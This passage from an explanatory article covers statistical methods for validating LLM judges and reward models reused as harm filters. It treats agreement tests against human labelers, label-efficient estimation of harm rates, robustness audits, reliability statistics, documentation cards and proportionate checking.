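by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the people, after an adjustment for running several tests at once.

In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, at least one model passed with at least one prompt on nine of ten datasets. But success depended on the criterion, even within a dataset. On SummEval's news summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency, so a pass on one criterion is weak evidence of a pass on another.

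When harm is rare, the basic test can pass a judge that finds none of it. Suppose three labelers agree on all 100 replies, five of which are harmful, and the judge calls every reply harmless. The judge ties with each labeler on 95 replies and loses on five, so ρ_J is 0.95 and ρ_A is 1. That difference is small enough for the judge to pass even with ε at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for unbalanced labels, which the company would need. They also warn that a team can help its judge pass by comparing it with poor labelers, so readers need to know who the labelers were and how well they agreed.

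*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people label every item. The test repeatedly draws at least three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how far agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. The test corrects agreement for chance, so it would reject the judge that calls everything harmless. In the example above, agreement would drop from 1 to about 0.48.

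Across 20 datasets, judges passed this test in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. A company that tries several prompts should save some fresh items for the final test, because each prompt is another chance to pass by luck. Both tests also treat the human labels as correct, so neither can detect errors that the judge shares with the labelers. A reward model outputs scores rather than labels, so its scores need a threshold before either test can be run with harm labels.

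### Combining judge scores with human labels

Many teams stop using human labels once a judge has passed some test of agreement. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping them. To estimate the share of harmful replies, the judge scores all N replies, people label a random n of them, and the judge's average error on those n corrects its overall average. With X for the judge's score and Y for the human label, the estimate is

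θ̂ = (average of X over all N replies) + (average of Y − X over the n labelled replies).

This doesn't borrow error rates from another setting, because the labelled replies are a random sample of the ones in question. Even a bad judge leaves the estimate unbiased. What a bad judge costs is labels. Let R² be the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's scores predict, and n* the number of labels that would give the desired precision without a judge. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of labels needed with one:

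n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²)].

For n* = 200 and N = 2,000, a judge with an R² of 0.7 reduces the requirement from 200 labels to 65. A helpfulness score that correlates only 0.22 with people's harm judgments, like the mismatched one in the invented matrix earlier, has an R² of about 0.05 and reduces the requirement only to 191. So in this design, a construct mismatch wastes effort but doesn't produce a wrong answer. Adding more judge scores can't make up for a low R², because the requirement never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 labels even for the better judge. Kim's method requires a pilot study to estimate R², and an optimistic estimate would leave the company with too few labels.

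Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, reduce the number of human labels needed further by choosing what people label as the results come in. Their method collects human labels more often where the judges' outputs leave the label hard to predict, and it remains valid if the team stops as soon as the estimate is precise enough. On Chatbot Arena, a large collection of human votes between chatbots, it needed about 870 labels to narrow an average to a range 0.10 wide, while the best rival method needed about 1,100.

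Both methods estimate averages, such as how much harm the chatbot produces. They can't show that the filter holds back the right replies.

### Stability when the wording changes

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, test whether messy input lowers a reward model's confidence in the better of two responses. For pairs where the better response is known, they compute the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives it. Then they make one of ten changes, such as adding typing errors or a stray web link to the prompt, or replacing words in the responses with synonyms, and compute the probability again. To find out whether an average drop could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual drops many times and count how often the resulting average is at least as large as the real one.

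On ordinary chat, 22 of 26 reward models became significantly less confident when the responses were translated into another language. Some of that drop is reasonable, since a reply in a language the user didn't write in is arguably worse. Zang and colleagues also found that the reward models most sensitive to such changes were worse at training language models in messy conditions (a rank correlation of −0.88). But that result comes from ten reward models, five chosen for low sensitivity and five for high, and leaving out the middle tends to exaggerate a correlation.

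For the company, this test is a more rigorous version of making edits that shouldn't change a score. It requires labelled pairs and detects only lost confidence, so it misses stable errors. For example, a helpfulness model that wrongly gives a refusal a probability of 0.02 both before and after a typing error would pass. The company can easily catch this by checking the probabilities themselves.

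### Reliability statistics that need no labels

Some statistics from educational testing need no human labels, which makes them tempting to a team in a hurry. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tried three of them on Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged whether short science answers contained each of ten required points. Zhu had assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so there was a correct verdict for every point, and it was possible to compute each statistic for a perfect scorer too. These are the results with a pass mark of five points, where one applies:

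| Statistic | What it describes | Haiku 4.5 | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | Whether the ten points rank answers consistently | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | How far answers lie from the pass mark, compared with the error in their scores | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | How well a result would hold up if the ten points were a sample from a larger set | 0.812 | 0.781 |
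| Actual accuracy | How often the pass or fail decision is correct | 0.928 | 1 |

Haiku 4.5 looks no worse than a perfect scorer on KR-20, and better than one on the next two statistics. All three depend heavily on the answers and the checklist. In simulations with Haiku's overall error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality. One judge with one prompt scored everything, so the data can't separate the judge's effect from that of the answers and checklist. A team can learn about the judge only by using correct labels or by rewording its instructions, and rewording shows only how much the verdicts depend on the wording.

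Zhu recommends reporting the two kinds of error separately. Haiku accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected 0.1% of present ones, which shows that it is too lenient. The study used one judge and artificial answers, so these rates won't carry over to other tasks, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on them.

### Whether documentation helps

The LLJ Cards that Chehbouni and colleagues published in September 2026 contain 45 questions for people who use language-model judges. One covers validating reused criteria. Another covers the texts being judged, including whether the team is reusing data collected for another purpose. Others cover whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all and what harm decisions based on the scores could cause.

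These are good questions, but none is directly about what the evaluator was originally built to measure. Leaving that out makes sense for a general model with a prompt, but for a reward model, the original purpose is the most important thing to know. The company could complete the cards without mentioning that its filter began as a helpfulness model. It should add a question about the original purpose, along with the claim, the threshold and the error rates.

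Chehbouni and colleagues derived the cards from existing literature and don't report testing whether the cards change what teams do. Developers fill in the intended-use sections of model cards very unevenly, which is a reason not to expect too much from these cards. Researchers could run a fairly simple trial by giving the cards to half of a group of teams before they choose an evaluator, then counting how many teams in each half collect labels for their own use case.

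### How much checking is enough

An obvious objection is that all this costs more than reusing an evaluator saves. For a live safety filter it may, and then the reuse was never a bargain. But most uses don't need every check, and a bad candidate usually fails one of the cheap ones. A reasonable scale would be:

| Use of the score | Proportionate checks |
|---|---|
| Deciding which replies a person reads first | A written claim and a few dozen pairs that separate the two constructs |
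| Publishing a rate of harmful replies | Also human labels on a random sample, and a corrected rate with its uncertainty |
| Holding back replies automatically | Also the surface-only check, edits in both directions, and a threshold tested by topic |
| Training another model on the score | The checks for a filter, except for the threshold if training uses raw scores, plus new human labels as the model's output changes |

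The company needs more labels to support a stronger claim. To say with 95% confidence that its filter misses fewer than 5% of harmful replies, it needs to test the filter on 59 harmful replies and find no misses. To say that the filter misses fewer than 1%, it needs 299 harmful replies, again with no misses. If 5% of its traffic is harmful, it would have to label about 6,000 randomly chosen replies to find 299 harmful ones. A company that can't label that many can still use the score to decide which replies its staff read first, as long as it doesn't treat the unread ones as safe.
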